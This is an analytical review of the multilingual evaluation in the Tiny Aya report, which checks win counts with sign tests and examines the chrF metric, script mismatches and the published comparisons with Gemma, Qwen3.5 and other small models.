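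Qwen3.5-4B leads Tiny Aya by 9.9 points, about 20 standard errors even in the worse case. Settings can move gaps by that much, and changing the language of the instructions moved one gap on INCLUDE by 7.2 points. But Qwen3.5 also leads by 11.8 points on INCLUDE and by 11.0 on Global PIQA, a commonsense test. The models generated their answers for Global PIQA, so an error in letter scoring couldn't have affected it. The lead is therefore almost certainly real, though its exact size is uncertain. Salamanca and colleagues deserve credit for adding Qwen3.5 to the comparison, since it came out a few weeks after Tiny Aya.

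Gemma's 3.8-point lead over Tiny Aya on INCLUDE is harder to judge. With 22,635 questions, the lead is about eight standard errors, but *Marco-MoE* (2026), a report on another family of multilingual models, puts Tiny Aya ahead by 1.3 points (53.9 to 52.6) on the same test. That comparison used the base versions with five examples in the prompt, so the reversal could come from the examples, the lack of instruction tuning or the different evaluation software.

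Kreutzer and colleagues tested six English wordings of the instruction on German INCLUDE questions, all asking for just the letter. Gemma 2 9B was level with Aya Expanse 8B under one wording and 8.7 points ahead under another. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/139, which suggests a test of 139 questions. A gap of 8.7 points would then be only 12 questions, so some of the swing may be noise. The models also generated their answers in that test, whereas the harness compares probabilities. Even so, a change of prompt could produce a lead of 3.8 points.

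### Forty-six languages out of 55

The most quotable claim is that Tiny Aya beats Gemma in 46 of the 55 languages of WMT24++. A sign test can check whether luck could explain this. It ignores the size of each win and asks how often a fair coin would give such a lopsided count. For W wins in n languages:

z = (W − n/2) / √(n/4)

A score of 46 out of 55 is 18.5 above the 27.5 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 3.7, so the gap is about 5 standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in a million comparisons.

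The count itself is doubtful, though. Salamanca and colleagues give 46 wins in two places and 41 in a third. Their table of scores by language, rounded to two decimal places, shows 37 wins, 10 losses and 8 ties, so the total would be at most 45 even if every tie were a narrow win. Taking the best of the four Tiny Aya versions in each language would give at least 44 wins and could give 46, but the claim is explicitly about Tiny Aya Global.

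| Test and source of the count | Wins | z |
|---|---|---|
| WMT24++, headline figure | 46 of 55 | 5.0 |
| WMT24++, second figure | 41 of 55 | 3.6 |
| WMT24++, scores by language, without ties | 37 of 47 | 3.9 |
| FLORES, figure in the text | 43 of 66 | 2.5 |
| FLORES, scores by language, without ties | 34 of 56 | 1.6 |

On WMT24++, the result holds whichever count is used. The z values are slightly too high, because Arabic, French, Portuguese, Swahili and Chinese each appear twice and all the translations share the same English source text, but the lead is too consistent to be luck. On FLORES, the z values by language are below the usual threshold of 1.96.

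A sign test can't detect a setting that lowers one model's scores in every language, and the more uniform the effect, the more convincing the test result looks. Suppose Gemma and Tiny Aya translated equally well into every language, but Gemma added surplus text half as long as the translation. By the formula from the section on translation prompts, chrF = 5x / (4 + k) with k = 1.5, Gemma would keep 91% of each score. Its average would fall from 46.0 to 41.8, almost exactly the published 41.9. Tiny Aya would win in all 55 languages, and z would rise to 7.4.

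This particular fault is unlikely. Gemma is a point ahead of Tiny Aya in German, French, Italian and Russian, and if it had lost 9% this way, its clean translations would be about six points better. The prompt also forbids commentary, and a similar instruction stopped almost all extra text from the larger Gemma 3 27B.

Repetition loops are a more realistic worry. Sacrebleu's default chrF pools its counts across all outputs, so a few long loops can noticeably lower the overall score. If normal translations are 120 characters long and loops stop at 4,000, about 15 loops per 1,000 outputs would account for Gemma's whole deficit. The output limit would determine how much each loop lowers the score, and it is one of the missing settings.

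### Where the translation lead comes from

On FLORES, nearly all of Tiny Aya's lead comes from languages that Gemma can barely translate. The rows below split the 66 languages by whether Gemma scores under 20.

| FLORES languages | Gemma | Tiny Aya | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 with Gemma under 20 | 8.2 | 30.1 | +21.9 |
| The other 50 | 47.5 | 47.3 | −0.2 |

The 16 languages include Welsh, Irish, Lao, Malagasy and Zulu. Because the split uses Gemma's own scores, it is bound to flatter Gemma in the second row. (The scores by language average 38.0 for Gemma and 43.2 for Tiny Aya, slightly below the published averages, and Salamanca and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

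Tiny Aya's average lead on FLORES is 3.2 standard errors in the paired test, but the sign test gives only 1.6. The results differ because Tiny Aya wins a modest majority of languages but wins some of them by 20 to 40 points. Its median lead is 1.5 points, compared with an average of 5.2. The average is useful to someone who needs Welsh, but the German score is more useful to someone who needs German, because Gemma leads by one point there.

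Tiny Aya's lead over Gemma is more widespread on WMT24++ than on FLORES. In the 48 languages in both tests, it leads by 3.4 points on WMT24++ and 1.1 on FLORES. In Bengali, for example, it leads by 2 points on WMT24++ but trails by 11 on FLORES. The tests use different texts and prompts, and either could explain the difference. Tiny Aya's developers monitored parts of FLORES during development, which might have tuned the model to that test, but in that case its lead should be larger on FLORES.

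*Marco-MoE* again reports the opposite order, with Gemma ahead of Tiny Aya. In its five-shot comparison of base models, Gemma leads on FLORES by 1.9 BLEU out of English and 2.4 into English, and on WMT24++ by 1.6 and 1.3. The prompts, metric and model versions all differ from Cohere's, but the choice of languages alone might explain the reversal on FLORES. The Marco models were trained on 28 languages besides English, none of them African, and their developers may have tested only those. Cohere published FLORES scores for 25 of these languages, and in those scores Gemma leads Tiny Aya by 2.8 chrF, or by 1.1 without Malay.

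So the two comparisons may both be right. Whoever picks the languages can decide the winner here without changing a single prompt.

The same problem affects the other rivals. SmolLM3 officially supports only English, German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. It averages 26.7 points less than Tiny Aya over the 66 languages of FLORES, but the difference is 1.4 points over the five supported languages other than English. Salamanca and colleagues point out SmolLM3's limited support and note that Google doesn't name the 140 languages that Gemma covers. Without that list, it is hard to group languages by whether Gemma has seen them, as "Déjà Vu" advises, but the comparison could have done this for SmolLM3 and Ministral.

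Tiny Aya's advantage in African languages probably reflects real ability and not just the translation setup. It also leads on translated arithmetic problems, which use a quite different prompt and metric, solving 39.2% in these languages compared with 17.6% for Gemma and 20.9% for Qwen3.5. Some of the rivals' failures could be answers in the wrong format, but gaps like Yoruba's, 42% to Gemma's 6%, are very large for a format problem alone.

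Tiny Aya seems "balanced", as Cohere describes it, across the languages it was built for, but much less so beyond them. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested the linguistic ability of models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that Tiny Aya leaned strongly towards the highest-resource languages and did worse than its rivals on low- and mid-resource ones. The test included languages outside Tiny Aya's 70, such as Abkhaz and Akuntsu, so the finding doesn't contradict Cohere's results.

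### Scores that look like the wrong alphabet

Some scores in Cohere's tables are too low to reflect a model's knowledge of the language. Qwen3.5-4B scores 3 chrF in Serbian on FLORES but 49 in Croatian, a very similar language, and GPT-4.1 gave Qwen3.5-4B's Serbian answers on mArenaHard 84 out of 100. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and the FLORES references are in Cyrillic. The prompt asks for "Serbian" without naming an alphabet, so Qwen3.5-4B probably wrote good Serbian in Latin letters and got almost no credit.

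Tiny Aya has a similar problem in Malay, where it scores 16 on FLORES and Gemma scores 60. In closely related Indonesian, Tiny Aya scores 67. Malay also has an Arabic-based script, which may explain the low score. TranslateGemma scores 1 in Punjabi, which is written in different scripts in India and Pakistan.

These cases are a clear model-by-setting interaction, since the same prompt greatly lowers a different model's score in each language. They have little effect on the averages. Raising Tiny Aya's Malay score to Gemma's level would add 0.7 points to its FLORES average, and raising Qwen3.5's Serbian score to the level of its Croatian score would also add 0.7 points to its average. But the published scores would badly mislead anyone choosing a model for Malay or Serbian. Naming the script in the prompt would be an easy fix.

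### One metric and one direction

The translation claims rest on chrF alone, which has weaknesses besides its poor handling of a wrong alphabet. Issaka and colleagues checked how well seven translation metrics predict a model's scores on other multilingual tests across languages. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the median correlation was 0.91 for the neural metric xCOMET, 0.79 for BLEU and 0.63 for chrF++. This suggests that chrF is a noisier measure of language ability than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that xCOMET ranks models better, because the correlations compare languages within one model.

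Cohere's team already had neural metrics available, having used xCOMET and AfriCOMET, a version of COMET for African languages, to choose the translation systems for its training data. But a neural metric alone would be no safer in the lowest-resource languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found that COMET ranked Qwen2.5-7B first on Fongbe, a language of Benin, although the model came last on every overlap-based metric, with a chrF++ of 5.3.

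The metrics tend to agree when the gap between models is large. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) reports three metrics for translation involving African languages on FLORES.

| Model | COMET | chrF++ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.405 | 17.4 | 5.0 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.588 | 30.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.602 | 30.6 | 11.4 |

Qwen3-4B is far behind on all three metrics, but Apertus leads Qwen3.5 on BLEU and trails it on the other two. Tiny Aya's 22-point lead in the languages Gemma can barely translate would very likely remain under a different metric, but its median lead of 2 points on WMT24++ might not.

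Both of Cohere's translation tests also go only from English into other languages, so they test how well a model writes Khmer, for example, but not how well it understands it. A model that reads Khmer better than it writes it would look weaker in these tests than it would to an English speaker using it to understand Khmer news. In the *Marco-MoE* comparison, Gemma and Tiny Aya ranked in the same order in both directions, but that is only one pair of base models.

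### The "Déjà Vu" checklist

The checklist has questions on prompts, metrics, statistics, averages, error analysis and reproducibility. These are the ones that bear most on Cohere's comparison.

| Question in the checklist | Tiny Aya report |
|---|---|
| Are the test prompts human-made or edited? | Yes for INCLUDE, FLORES and WMT24++; only partly for Global MMLU |
| Is the metric adequate for every language? | Doubtful, with chrF alone |
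| Are there significance tests? | No |
| Are there scores by task and language? | Yes for translation, mathematics and open-ended tasks |
| Do the averages allow for language support? | Only in the discussion |
| Is there a qualitative error analysis? | Language-confusion rates, but not for translation |
| Are the exact prompts public? | Yes for generation; harness defaults for the rest |
| Are the metric's settings documented? | Yes, as the sacrebleu default |
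| Are the model outputs public? | The report doesn't mention any |

The missing significance tests would have been easy to run, because sacrebleu has them built in. A separate test for each of the 55 languages will produce a few false positives, and Kreutzer and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold in that case. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so a win in one language would need a p-value below about 0.1%.

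Cohere's team reported scores by language better than most developers do. Without those scores, nobody outside Cohere could have recounted the 46 wins or noticed the Malay score. But we can't tell from the scores alone what caused these results. Gemma scored 10 chrF in Malayalam on WMT24++ and 40 in Tamil and Telugu, which could mean that it knows little Malayalam, got stuck repeating itself, or answered in another language. Anyone with the outputs could find out in a few minutes, and could also rescore every model with a second metric without rerunning them.
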